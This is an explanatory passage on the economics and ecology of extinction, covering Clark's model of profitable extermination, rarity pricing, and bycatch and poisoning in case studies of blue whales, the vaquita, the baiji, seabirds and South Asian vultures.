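Some of the killing was hostile. Farmers shot passenger pigeons for eating their newly sown grain, but this persecution was on a much smaller scale than the trade in meat. In the 1840s, men on the Scottish islands of St Kilda killed a great auk they had caught because they believed it was a witch that had raised a storm. This fits the hostility model because they were trying to remove a threat, even though it was imaginary.

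The collectors are harder to classify. Feather merchants needed a living population, but a museum needed only one or two skins and had reason to buy quickly if it heard that a bird was dying out. Anyone who already owned a great auk skin also stood to gain when the supply ended, because its value rose. However, the men who rowed out to Eldey in 1844 owned no collections and went for the dealer's money.

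## When hunting a species to extinction is profitable

The pigeon dealers and the sea cow hunters lost their supply when the animals ran out, but even a hunter who owned a whole species would not always have a financial reason to preserve it. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that if the animals breed slowly and the last ones are cheap to catch, an owner can make more money by killing them all and investing the proceeds than by preserving the species.

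Clark's example was the blue whale, whose largest subspecies, the Antarctic blue whale, came close to extinction. *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA* reports that whalers killed more than 345,000 Antarctic blue whales between 1904 and 1972, from an original population of between 235,000 and 307,000. The kill could exceed the original population because calves were born throughout the period. Fewer than 400 whales were left. *Satellite tag derived data from two Antarctic blue whales* gives a lower total of about 290,000 killed and a similar minimum population of about 360.

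### Growth, cost and open access

The model that economists use for such cases starts with how fast a population grows when nobody hunts it. Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, uses the logistic equation:

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

F(x) is the number of animals that a population of x animals adds in a year. A small population grows at the yearly rate r. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births and deaths balance.

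Suppose K is 250,000 whales and r is 0.05, or 5% a year. A population of 10,000 adds 480 whales a year because there are few mothers. A population of 240,000 also adds 480, because it has almost reached the limit of its food supply. Growth is fastest at half of K, where 125,000 whales add 3,125 a year. That number is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that hunters can take every year without shrinking the population.

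The catch depends on how hard people hunt and how many whales there are to find:

h = qxE

Here h is the yearly catch and E is the hunting effort, for example the number of boats that work a full season. The catchability q is the share of the whales that one boat takes in a season. If a whale sells for p and a boat costs c per season, the fleet's profit is (pqx − c)E.

Say a boat costs $1 million a season and takes 0.1% of the whales, and each whale sells for $10,000. With 250,000 whales in the sea, the boat catches 250 and earns $2.5 million. With 100,000, it catches 100 and only breaks even. Under open access, where anybody may hunt, boats keep arriving while there is a profit to be made and leave when there isn't. The population therefore settles where revenue equals cost:

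x = c/(pq)

In this example, hunting stops being profitable when the population falls to 100,000 whales. The economist H. S. Gordon worked out this result for fisheries in 1954. The cost of catching one whale is c/(qx), which rises as whales become scarce. It is $10,000 when there are 100,000 whales, $1 million when there are 1,000 and $100 million when there are ten. Hunters who follow their profits therefore stop long before they reach the last whale.

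The formula also implies that a higher price leads to fewer whales, which Clark describes as "upside down". In most trades, a higher price encourages people to build up productive capacity. If the price of a whale doubles to $20,000, the population falls to 50,000. A boat that finds whales twice as easily has the same effect. Nobody owns the whales, so nobody gains by leaving one for later.

The rising cost of hunting a scarce species protects it only if the survivors can still breed successfully. Commercial hunters stopped pursuing passenger pigeons when the flocks became too small to pay for the trip, but the species died out anyway.

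### What a single owner would do

Ownership is the usual remedy for open access. Suppose one company owns every blue whale, can keep everyone else out and wants to make as much money as possible. It values money now above the same sum later because it can earn interest elsewhere. Its discount rate, δ, is the rate at which it marks down future income. If δ is 5%, $105 next year is worth as much to the company as $100 today.

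Assume for now that catching a whale costs almost nothing. The company can kill a whale, sell it and earn δ on the money, or it can leave the whale to breed. One more whale left in the sea changes the population's yearly growth by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve. While that is less than δ, the company gains by killing, and once it is more, the company gains by waiting. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the resulting rule:

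F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) = δ

Solving for x gives the number of whales the company should keep:

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

For 250,000 whales that grow at up to 5% a year, the results are as follows.

| Discount rate | Whales kept | Share of K | Catch in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125,000 | 50% | 3,125 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 40% | 3,000 |
| 3% | 50,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 25,000 | 10% | 1,125 |
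| 5% or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last row is easy to check. At $10,000 each, the whole population sells for $2.5 billion, which earns $125 million a year indefinitely at 5% interest. If the company keeps 125,000 whales instead, it earns $62.5 million a year in interest from selling the other half and about $31 million from the yearly catch, roughly $31 million less in total. At 3%, keeping some whales is more profitable. Killing them all earns $75 million a year, while keeping 50,000 earns $80 million, with $60 million from interest and $20 million from the yearly catch.

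The company can choose extinction without being reckless or hostile. At a discount rate of 5%, it values a sale ten years from now at about three-fifths of a sale today, which is fairly patient by business standards. It would keep the whales if they bred faster, but at their actual breeding rate they are a worse investment than others that pay 5%. This is a pure case of the use model, since the company wants the whales' bodies and has nothing against the animals. Unlike the hunters of the sea cow and the passenger pigeon, the company is better off after the species has gone.

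### Clark's conditions and the objections to them

Clark's result depends on two conditions. First, even the last animal must sell for more than it costs to catch, or p > c(0), where p is the price of an animal and c(x) is the cost of catching one when x are left. Second, the discount rate δ must be high enough compared with the growth rate r. Published versions of this second condition differ. Munro and Sumaila show that δ > r is enough when the cost of catching an animal doesn't depend on how many are left, and they give Clark's own, more rigorous condition as δ > 2r. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark as saying that extinction will follow whenever δ is more than twice "the maximum reproductive potential of the population", but later restates the condition with r instead of 2r.

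Including hunting costs reconciles the two versions. If whales become harder to find as they become rarer, a living whale benefits the owner both by breeding and by making other whales cheaper to catch. Each year, the breeding is worth at most r times the profit from killing the whale. The saving in hunting costs is also worth at most that much, provided that p exceeds c(0) and costs rise more and more steeply as numbers fall. A discount rate above 2r therefore outweighs the two benefits combined. Between r and 2r, the outcome depends on the hunting costs.

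According to Struben, Clark assumed in his whale example that the population could grow by at most about 10% a year. Extinction would then be certain to be profitable only at a discount rate above 20%, or above 10% if the last whales cost no more to catch than the first. Struben rebuilt the example as a simulation. An owner who maximised yearly profit and ignored interest kept about 92,000 whales, three-quarters of the natural number. An owner who discounted future income kept far fewer, and none when the discount rate matched the growth rate. In some runs, though, the owner ended up hunting at a loss, which a real owner would avoid.

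Steller's sea cow fits the conditions better. The animals grazed just off the beach, so the last one was probably not much harder to kill than the first. If the hunting study's implied growth rate of about 1.1% a year is right, an owner of the herd could have profited from exterminating it at any discount rate above 2.2%, a rate that most merchants would consider low.

Many species are safer than this because the first condition fails. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) examined a well-known model in which profitable management always drove slow-growing species to extinction. He traced this result to an assumption about how catches depend on labour. When he replaced it with Gordon's assumption, that each worker's catch falls towards zero as the stock does, the owner always stopped short of extinction, however slowly the species grew.

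Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the animals live. It suits fish scattered across an ocean, but a crew that finds a dense shoal can fill its nets even when few shoals are left. Habitat loss can have a similar effect on land. According to *Primates in peril*, monkeys and apes may stay about as dense in a shrinking forest, at least for a while, so hunters find them as easily as before. Blue whales are more like the scattered fish. In *Modeling population status and demographic rates of baleen whales*, Rand (2026) used whalers' records of marked animals to show that Antarctic blue whales move frequently around the Southern Ocean. A company that hunted only blue whales would probably have given up before it found the last one.

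Clark had written that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". In 2007 the economists Quentin Grafton and Tom Kompas and the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn replied with data from four fisheries, for two Pacific tunas and for Australian tiger prawns and orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn worked, they found that profits turn negative long before a stock is gone. They also found that a larger stock could pay for itself, because crews needed 20–30% less effort to take the same catch or slightly less.

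Clark and his colleagues disputed this, and the argument turned on two exponents in a more general catch equation:

h = qE^α x^β

The exponent α sets how strongly the catch responds to effort, and β sets how strongly it responds to the number of animals. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never the most profitable choice at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the most profitable choice under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Munro and Sumaila point out that the critics' own estimates of α and β for one of the four fisheries added up to exactly 1. Munro was Clark's co-author, so he is not a neutral judge, but the point is fair. The four fisheries are also a poor sample for testing whether anybody ever profits from extinction, because all of them were still worth studying in 2007.

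The discount rate alone does not determine whether extinction is the best choice. Clark's simple version assumes that every animal brings the same profit however many the owner sells. If selling many animals at once lowers the price, the owner has less reason to sell them all at once. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that under such conditions a high discount rate makes extinction the best choice only when the starting population is small.

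Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added a case in which extinction is profitable even at a low discount rate. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. Just above that level, the population grows so slowly that an owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch. If hunting below the minimum is still profitable, killing the remaining animals is worth more than waiting, even if the cost of catching the last one is unlimited. An owner who would have conserved a species when it was common may therefore hunt it to extinction once open-access hunting has nearly destroyed it.

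Munro and Sumaila give two reasons why a government might decide differently from a company. The government's discount rate is likely to be lower, and it may count existence value, which is what people would pay just to know that a species survives. A company has little reason to count existence value because it can't easily sell it.

### Prices that rise with rarity

The rising cost of catching scarce animals protects the last of them only if the price stays below that cost. Collectors paid more for the great auk as it became rarer, and Courchamp and colleagues added this behaviour to the open-access model by letting the price, p, rise as the population, x, falls. The cost of catching one animal, c/(qx), doubles each time the population halves. If the price more than doubles with each halving, hunting eventually becomes profitable again at low numbers.

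The model then has two balance points instead of one. The population is stable at the upper one, as before, but the lower one is a threshold. A population just above it recovers because hunters lose money and stop, but below it each kill raises the price, which attracts more hunters, until no animals are left. A species could survive moderate hunting for decades and then be hunted to extinction after a disease or a bad winter pushes it below the threshold.

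The evidence that rare species cost more is reasonably good. Courchamp and colleagues found that collectors in Papua New Guinea paid more for rarer butterflies, after allowing for wingspan. Among 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives, hunting trophies from the rarer kinds also cost more, after allowing for trophy size. A large French dealer charged more for reptiles and amphibians listed under CITES, the treaty that controls trade in endangered species, than for unlisted ones of the same weight.

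They also looked at 133 species that CITES had moved from its second list, which restricts trade, to its first, which nearly bans it. Smugglers were known to trade 89 of them. Illegal trade peaked markedly around the time of the change for 23 of those species, but not for the other 66. Official recognition of their rarity may have made the 23 more desirable, but dealers can learn of a proposed ban up to a year ahead, so some may have been stocking up.

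None of this shows that rarity itself drives the price. White abalone, a Californian shellfish, became much more expensive as catches collapsed, but so would any popular food in short supply. Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not proof, and that a true test would have to follow demand for one species as it became rarer. Three years later, *Fatal attraction* and *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time* both noted that nobody had yet demonstrated that people value rarity, an idea central to the theory. High prices can help a species if somebody controls the hunting. *Cat Dilemma* notes that well-managed trophy hunts have paid for the protection of some animals and their habitat, while badly set quotas have led to overhunting of others.

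The most telling case is the Chinese bahaba, a large fish whose swim bladder is used in traditional medicine to prevent miscarriage. By the 1990s crews were catching fewer than six a year, less than 1% of the catch in the 1960s, yet 100–200 boats still hunted it. One large bladder had sold for $64,000 in the 1980s. Even at that price, five fish a year would bring 100 boats an average of only $3,200 each. The crews were either gambling on a lucky catch or, more likely, also earning money from other fish.

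### Rare animals met during other hunts

A crew that makes its living from a common species has already paid for the boat, the fuel and the search. If it meets a rare animal, the only extra cost is killing and processing it. Rare species are usually protected because they cost more to hunt as their numbers fall, but such opportunistic hunting can remove that protection even if the price of the animal doesn't rise. In Clark's terms, the common species makes c(0), the cost of catching the last animals, small.

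Hunting also doesn't ease off as the rare animals disappear, just as it didn't for the hypothetical island cats that had rabbits to eat. In the model, a small population grows at a yearly rate r and loses a share qE to hunting each year, where E is now the hunting effort that the common species can support. The rare species dies out if qE stays above r.

Blue whales were exposed to opportunistic killing because Antarctic fleets also hunted fin whales and, later, sei whales. The blue whale was among the most valuable of these species, so a gunner who came across one had good reason to shoot it. The clearest records of such killing come from the seas off south-western Europe, where blue whales had been protected since 1954 but whalers went on killing them until 1979. *Unreported catches, impact of whaling and current status of blue whales* (Aguilar and Borrell, 2022) examines original whaling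 records from the region and identifies 60 catches, 31 of which the whalers had logged as fin whales.

False labels suggest that the crews were supposed to be hunting fin whales, though they don't prove that every blue whale was a chance encounter. The crews killed only about one blue whale a year over 55 years. Whether that matters depends on the size of the population. If a population can grow by 5% a year, one death a year makes little difference to 1,000 whales but is enough to stop 20 from recovering.

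Opportunistic hunting ends if the common species collapses as well, because the fleet goes home. It should also be easier to stop than a hunt for the rare species alone, because a crew that has come for fin whales loses only part of its income by sparing the blue whales it meets. But stopping it requires inspectors who can see what the crew has killed.

### How the blue whale survived

Fleets from several countries competed for the Antarctic blue whale, which no company ever owned, and they reduced it much further than Clark's owner would have done under most assumptions. If r was about 10%, as in his example, an owner with a discount rate of 5% and negligible hunting costs would have kept about 62,500 of the original 250,000 whales, whereas the fleets left a few hundred.

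The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, began protecting the subspecies in 1964, but Soviet fleets kept killing it illegally until the early 1970s. Rand estimates that the population had fallen to 0.2% of its original size by the end of whaling. The subspecies survived because governments stopped the hunt before whalers had found the last whales, and because those whales were spread across an ocean.

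The Antarctic blue whale's recovery from whaling is hard to measure. Sighting surveys put the population at 2,280 in 1998. *Capture-recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate* (Olson, Kinzey and colleagues, 2025) estimated 1,817 whales for the 2018/19 season, with a range from 714 to 4,624, and growth of 10–11% a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 2,280 whales growing at 10% a year would have passed 15,000 by then. Olson and colleagues say their total may be too low because the surveys covered some areas better than others. Rand's assessment also finds that the population is growing, but puts it at less than 2% of its level before whaling and many decades from recovery.

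## The vaquita, the baiji and deaths in fishing gear

The vaquita, a porpoise about 1.5 metres long, lives only in the northern Gulf of California, in Mexico, and perhaps ten are left. Vaquitas drown in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh that fishermen set for shrimp and fish. The fishermen have no use for them, whereas whalers hunting fin whales could sell a blue whale if they came across one.

One of those fish is the totoaba, which is itself endangered. Users of Chinese medicine prize its swim bladder, as they do the bahaba's. A bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, according to Martinez and Morland (2026), in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*. Mexico banned totoaba fishing in 1975, but illegal fishing has surged again since about 2010. In 2023 US customs officers seized $2.7 million worth of bladders in Arizona, according to SeafoodSource's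 *Mexican government claims it has completed goals for protecting endangered vaquita*. Shrimp nets also kill vaquitas. NOAA Fisheries' *Abundance and Trends* reports that vaquitas die in most, if not all, types of gillnet in the area.

### The decline of the vaquita

The only direct estimate of vaquita deaths in fishing gear comes from 1993–94, when boats from one of the two ports in the species' range killed about 39 a year. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group puts the total at about 78 if the other port's boats killed as many. A population of 600 that can grow by 4% a year can replace at most 24 deaths a year.

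| Year | Best estimate | Range | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 567 | 177–1,073 | Whole population |
| 2008 | 245 | 68–884 | Whole population |
| 2015 | 100 | 47–191 | Whole population (first published as about 60) |
| 2018 | 9 | 6–19 | Whole population, projected from 2015 |
| 2019 | – | 7–15 | Animals seen |
| 2021 | 7–8 | 5–13 | Animals seen |
| 2023 | – | 8–12 | Animals seen |
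| 2024 | – | 6–8 | Animals seen |
| 2025 | – | 7–10 | Animals seen |

Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues (2019), in *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)*, tracked the steepest part of the decline with underwater microphones, because vaquitas click almost continuously. The average number of clicks each detector picked up per day fell by 99%, from 4.37 in 2011 to 0.052 in 2018. Applied to the 2015 estimate of 60 vaquitas, this trend would have left four in 2018. But observers had seen at least six that year and seven the year before, so the researchers discarded every simulated history with fewer animals than that. The remaining histories gave about nine vaquitas in 2018 and implied about 100 in 2015.

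The figures since 2019 are minimums because observers miss some vaquitas, which avoid ships and are hard to spot in any wind. After each survey, the observers assign probabilities to the number of different animals they saw. In *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025*, Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2025) give a 67% probability that observers saw 7–10 that September. The researchers consider the counts too uncertain to show a trend, but found no sign of the earlier decline of about 45% a year. At that rate, the nine vaquitas of 2018 would have fallen to one or two by 2021, but observers saw 5–13 that year, according to NOAA Fisheries.

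There is no vaquita count for 2026. *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2026) describes three brief sightings in rough seas during a ten-day training cruise in May. The next survey is due in spring 2027.

### Why accidental killing can continue to zero

The growth model for hunted whales needs only a small change to cover a species that dies by accident:

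yearly change = rx(1 − x/K) − bEx

Here x is the number of vaquitas and, as before, r is the growth rate of a small population and K is the carrying capacity. E is the fishing effort, and b is the share of the vaquitas that one unit of effort kills in a year, so the nets together kill a share bE of the vaquitas each year.

Fishing effort, E, depends on the price and abundance of shrimp and totoaba. Unlike the effort in a hunt for a single species, it does not fall as vaquitas become scarce.

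If bE is smaller than r, the population settles at K(1 − bE/r). If bE is larger, the species dies out.

Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues give the vaquita's maximum growth rate as about 4% a year, or perhaps 6% if females can calve every year. If r = 0.04 and nets kill 10% of the animals each year, the population shrinks by 6% a year. Starting from 567, about 305 are left after ten years and 26 after fifty, and the last one dies after about a century. Halving the number of nets would not save the species, because nets would still kill 5% a year, more than the 4% growth rate. Fishermen would have to remove more than 60% of the nets. If they removed 70%, nets would kill 3% a year and the population would settle at a quarter of the carrying capacity, K.

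The real death rate was higher than in this example. *Exploring Trade-Offs between Fisheries and Conservation of the Vaquita Porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* (Morzaria-Luna, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2012) used an estimate of 15% for 2007. Between 2011 and 2015 the population fell by about 34% a year, which implies that nets were killing more than a third of all vaquitas each year.

Individual crews may hardly notice such a decline. Suppose 500 boats together kill 10% of the vaquitas each year. When there are 500 vaquitas, the boats kill 50 a year, so each boat catches one about every ten years. When there are ten, the boats kill one a year, so each boat catches one about every 500 years, even though the risk to each vaquita is the same.

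### Bans and concrete blocks

In 1999, CIRVA, the international committee that advises Mexico's government on the vaquita, recommended immediate research on gear to replace gillnets, and in 2004 it called an immediate gillnet ban "the minimum action required" (CIRVA, 2026).

The government instead created a refuge, which it began to enforce in 2008, and offered fishermen money. By 2011 they could take about $3,500 a year to stay out of the refuge, about $25,000 to exchange their nets for safer gear, or up to $35,000 to hand in their boats, nets and permits. At recent Asian prices, one totoaba bladder can sell for nearly three times the yearly payment, though the fisherman presumably gets only part of that. Mongabay (2015) reports that enforcement was lax, and the decline continued.

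In 2015 Mexico banned gillnets throughout the vaquita's range for two years and spent $74 million on compensation. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues found no evidence that the decline slowed. In the 2018 totoaba season alone, the authorities and conservation groups removed 400 working totoaba nets. Of ten vaquitas found dead between 2016 and 2019, eight were in good enough condition to establish the cause, and all eight had died in gillnets.

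Stricter rules followed in 2020, but inspectors in the port of San Felipe let boats leave with gillnets on board. CIRVA also notes that officially reported shrimp landings rose from 155 tonnes in 2019 to 1,080 tonnes in 2023, although most permits were for small trawl nets, which observers rarely saw in use. Fishermen also send illegal catch to processors in other regions, according to a summary of CEC's *Vaquita Porpoise* (2025) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a US campaign group. *Vaquita Porpoise* is an official review of Mexico's enforcement by the CEC, a body that Canada, Mexico and the United States run together.

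In early 2026 a Mexican official acknowledged to the committee that the 2020 rules had been impossible to enforce and would remain so (CIRVA, 2026). On one day that January, radar on a conservation group's ship had picked up 80 boats that may have been fishing with nets inside the refuge.

In 2022 the Mexican navy began to sink concrete blocks with three-metre metal hooks, which snag nets, in the small area where vaquitas spend most of their time. Since then, the blocks and patrols have nearly eliminated gillnets there, according to Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and Taylor (2025), in *Joint visual and acoustic survey finds vaquitas surviving and reproducing*. CIRVA describes the blocks as the only measure that has proved effective. But they can't be the whole reason the vaquita has survived, because the counts of 2019 and 2021 suggest the decline had slowed before the navy laid them. The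 protected waters cover only 12% of the range vaquitas used in 2015.

In October 2026 the government reduced the area of the gillnet ban by 86%, to 1,562 square kilometres. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife while letting fishermen earn a better living. The Center for Biological Diversity objects in *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) that the change opens most of the vaquita's remaining habitat to gillnets. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs CIRVA, told Martinez and Morland that he hoped a smaller area would concentrate the effort, but the biologist Gerardo Ceballos said the government could not enforce the rules even in the smaller area.

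CIRVA had accepted the case for a smaller ban. Its main objection to the draft rules was that they provided no blocks for the shallow waters north-west of the existing blocks, where observers had seen mothers with calves. Two of the three sightings in May 2026 were in that area.

### The baiji

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze river system in China, is probably extinct. Biologists estimated a population of about 400 around 1980, and a search in 1997 found 13. In November and December 2006, the crews of two ships surveyed the main river from Yichang to Shanghai, nearly all of the baiji's known range. They watched from the deck and listened with underwater microphones but found no baiji, although they saw many finless porpoises, a smaller species in the same river.

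The Red List still classes the baiji as Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct). It is the last species in its family, which is the only whole family that Wiens and Saban found listed as possibly extinct.

Dams, ships and pollution all damaged the Yangtze, but the survey team led by Samuel Turvey concluded that fishing gear was probably the main cause of the baiji's decline. At least half of the baiji deaths recorded in the 1970s and 1980s involved gear, especially rolling hooks, lines of bare, sharp hooks that snag passing fish. In the 1990s, fishing with electric current accounted for about 40% of known deaths. These records may overstate the share of deaths caused by fishing, because fishermen find the dolphins caught on their hooks, while a dolphin weakened by pollution may sink unseen.

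The Three Gorges Dam probably came too late to explain most of the baiji's decline, because its reservoir began to fill in 2003, when very few baiji can have been left. Dams may still have played a part, since an older one, Gezhouba, had blocked the river near the top of the baiji's range since 1981. Evidence from the Yangtze's finless porpoises also suggests that fishing was a threat. Their estimated number rose from 1,012 in 2017 to 1,249 in 2022, a year after China banned fishing on the river, although the dams and most of the ships were still there. The ban also left the porpoises more fish to eat, so fewer deaths in fishing gear may explain only part of the increase.

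### Longlines and albatrosses

Longline crews have shown that some of these deaths can be prevented cheaply. A longline carries thousands of baited hooks. As it runs off the stern, albatrosses and petrels dive for the bait, swallow hooks and drown when the line sinks. Crews can keep most of the birds from the bait by towing a rope with bright streamers above it, adding weights so that the hooks sink faster, or setting the line at night.

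In Namibia, researchers estimated that longlines for bottom-living fish killed about 22,000 seabirds in 2009. The government made streamer lines compulsory in 2015, and the estimate for 2018 was about 215. Both estimates are rough, but a fall of about 99% is far too large to be a counting error.

Other fleets have been slower. A global review in 2011 estimated that longlines killed at least 160,000 seabirds a year. Tuna fleets in much of the southern oceans must now use similar measures, but independent observers see only a small share of their fishing.

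### Who bears the cost

A vaquita's death in a totoaba net fits the indifference model because the fishermen gain nothing from it. The death of the totoaba they are trying to catch fits the use model. Some fishermen have removed or stolen the microphones that researchers use to track vaquitas, but that is hostility to surveillance or to the rules, and nothing suggests that anybody hunts the species.

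Saving the vaquita would have been cheap for Mexico as a whole. Morzaria-Luna and colleagues simulated closing the vaquita's 2008 range to gillnets and driftnets while letting shrimp crews use a light trawl that catches no vaquitas. In the simulation, the number of adults doubled over 30 years. The closure cost the fisheries $42 million in present value compared with the most profitable option, less than the government later spent on compensation for its two-year ban. The simulation did not include any increase in illegal fishing, and the crews who used gillnets for fish never made up their losses.

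Shrimp crews had reasons to keep their old nets too. In trials, the light trawl caught 13–56% less shrimp, depending partly on the crew's skill. It can also get tangled in other people's gillnets, so a crew that switched alone was worse off than if everybody had switched. According to CIRVA, earlier tests of safer gear did not help persuade crews to switch because they often took place where there was little to catch.

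A streamer line costs a longline crew very little by comparison, and it saves bait, which leaves more hooks able to catch fish. This difference in cost explains the uneven uptake better than ignorance does, because people knew about the deaths in both fisheries. The concrete blocks also work through cost, because a crew that sets a gillnet among them risks losing the net.

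## Vultures, birds of prey and unintended poisoning

Farmers unintentionally wiped out most of South Asia's vultures by giving a painkiller to sick cattle. For ten years nobody knew that the drug was killing the birds, whereas a fisherman who hauls in a drowned vaquita can see what killed it.

Three species suffered most of the losses: the white-rumped vulture (also called the Oriental white-backed vulture), the Indian vulture and the slender-billed vulture. They fed largely on dead livestock, which farmers left in the open. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, according to *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024). In 1985 the vulture specialist David Houston wrote that the white-rumped vulture's ability to live alongside people "probably makes it the least vulnerable of all vultures" (quoted by the British Ornithologists' Union, BOU).

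Farmers began using the drug in about 1994. Road counts in *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* show that by 2007 India's white-rumped vultures had fallen to 0.1% of their early-1990s numbers, and the other two species combined to 3.2%. A fall of 99.9% in 13 years is a loss of about 40% of the remaining birds each year. Frank and Sudarshan call it the fastest decline on record for any bird.

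### How researchers found the cause

People at first suspected pesticides, an unknown disease and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug* reports that in 1999 a journal was about to publish a paper blaming pesticides when its authors withdrew it, because a virus had become the favoured explanation.

Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues examined 259 dead white-rumped vultures for *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004). They found that 85% had visceral gout, a coating of uric acid crystals on the internal organs that usually indicates kidney failure in birds. Most of the bodies had decayed too far for laboratory work, so the team ran detailed tests on 42 fresh ones. The birds with gout were mostly well fed, and their kidneys had failed suddenly, which suggested a poison. But the team found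 no toxic levels of heavy metals or pesticides, and no sign of the viruses known to damage birds' kidneys.

Because the vultures fed on dead livestock, the researchers then asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock medicines they supplied, and looked for any that could damage kidneys and act when swallowed. Only diclofenac, a common painkiller for people and cattle, met both conditions. They found the drug in the kidneys of all 25 vultures tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 tested that did not have kidney failure.

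The diclofenac residues in the diseased vultures were strong evidence, but sick birds might simply clear the drug more slowly. To test whether the drug caused the disease, Oaks and colleagues fed 20 captive vultures meat from buffalo or goats treated with diclofenac. Thirteen died of kidney failure, including all ten that had received the highest doses, while six birds fed untreated meat survived. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reported the same residues and gout in dead vultures elsewhere in the region, evidence that the drug was also killing birds outside Pakistan.

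### Why a few lethal carcasses were enough

Most cattle had received no diclofenac shortly before they died, so it may seem odd that the drug could nearly eliminate the vultures. The explanation is how often a vulture eats. If a share C of carcasses is lethal and a vulture feeds every F days, its chance of escaping poisoning for a year is

(1 − C)^(365/F)

A vulture feeds every two or three days, or about 120–180 times a year, and each meal carries the same small risk.

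| Share of carcasses that are lethal | Vultures poisoned per year, feeding every three days | Vultures poisoned per year, feeding every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 17% |
| 0.25% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 46% | 60% |
| 1% | 71% | 84% |

The full model in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* also includes breeding and natural deaths. In this model, the observed declines could occur with between 1 in 760 and 1 in 130 carcasses (0.13–0.77%) containing a lethal dose of diclofenac, depending on the population and the assumptions.

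In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) examined whether the real share was that high. They measured diclofenac in the livers of 1,848 dead farm animals collected across India in 2004 and 2005. About 10% contained the drug. Many of these carcasses would not have killed a vulture, so the team estimated the dose in an average meal and used the feeding trials in Pakistan to convert it into a risk of death, which was 0.9–3.2% per meal.

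The survey results implied that the white-rumped vulture should have been declining by 80–99% a year, more than enough to account for the 48% annual fall in road counts between 2000 and 2003. To explain the difference, Green and colleagues suggest that vultures had already disappeared from the worst areas, that farmers may have used more of the drug after the counts, and that the surviving birds may have been less sensitive to it. The highest predictions also depend on one captive vulture that died after a tiny dose. The survey therefore can't give a precise death rate, but a second major cause is hardly needed to explain the decline.

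As with porpoises in gillnets, the risk to each animal did not fall as the species became rare, because farmers treated their cattle regardless of how many vultures were left. Vultures also breed too slowly to make up for much poisoning. BOU reports that the white-rumped vulture population can grow by at most about 9% a year. By the formula above, if about one carcass in 1,400 were lethal, poisoning would cancel that growth for birds that feed every three days.

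### Bans, substitutes and the latest counts

In 2004 Oaks warned that the vultures could be extinct in two to five years, according to AVMA's *Veterinary drug kills vultures abroad*. His own figure of a 30% decline each year would leave about a sixth of the birds after five years, so the warning was too pessimistic. The danger was still real, and India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006.

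Researchers had found a substitute, meloxicam, which is safe for vultures and costs about the same. Its main drawback is that it takes about four hours to work in cattle, while diclofenac takes 15 minutes. Farmers could also get diclofenac made for people. India banned large vials of it in 2015, but the RSPB's *Spotlight on Asia's vultures 20 years after game-changing drug ban* reports that Indian companies still make and distribute them. Some vets and farmers switched to other painkillers that also kill vultures, and India began to ban those only in 2023.

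Nepal did better, which the University of Cambridge credits to a campaign by government agencies and a conservation group among vets, pharmacists and farmers. The campaign had removed diclofenac from sale by 2012, and Nepal's white-rumped vultures have increased by about 13% a year since then. That is slightly above the 9% expected from their breeding and survival rates, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference need not be due to immigration from India.

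India's vultures have stopped declining rapidly but have not clearly recovered. Between 2023 and 2025 the Wildlife Institute of India (2025) checked 425 sites where vultures had once nested and found nests at only 120, though it also found new nesting sites. The table compares the institute's count of breeding adults with the worldwide estimates in BirdLife International's *White-rumped Vulture Gyps bengalensis* (2024) and its factsheets on the Indian vulture and the slender-billed vulture.

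| Species | Breeding adults found in India | Mature birds worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| White-rumped vulture | 1,780–1,890 | 4,000–6,000 |
| Indian vulture | 2,058–2,758 | 5,000–15,000 |
| Slender-billed vulture | 40 | 730–870 |

The Indian figures are minimums, because surveyors counted only the nests they could find. The slender-billed vulture's position is still precarious, since none of its 47 known former nesting sites was in use. Besides poison, vultures face electrocution, which Choudhary (2026) describes as a growing threat in *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*.

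### The human deaths that followed

A group of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or in rivers and fed dogs and rats, which can spread disease. Frank and Sudarshan estimated how many people died as a result.

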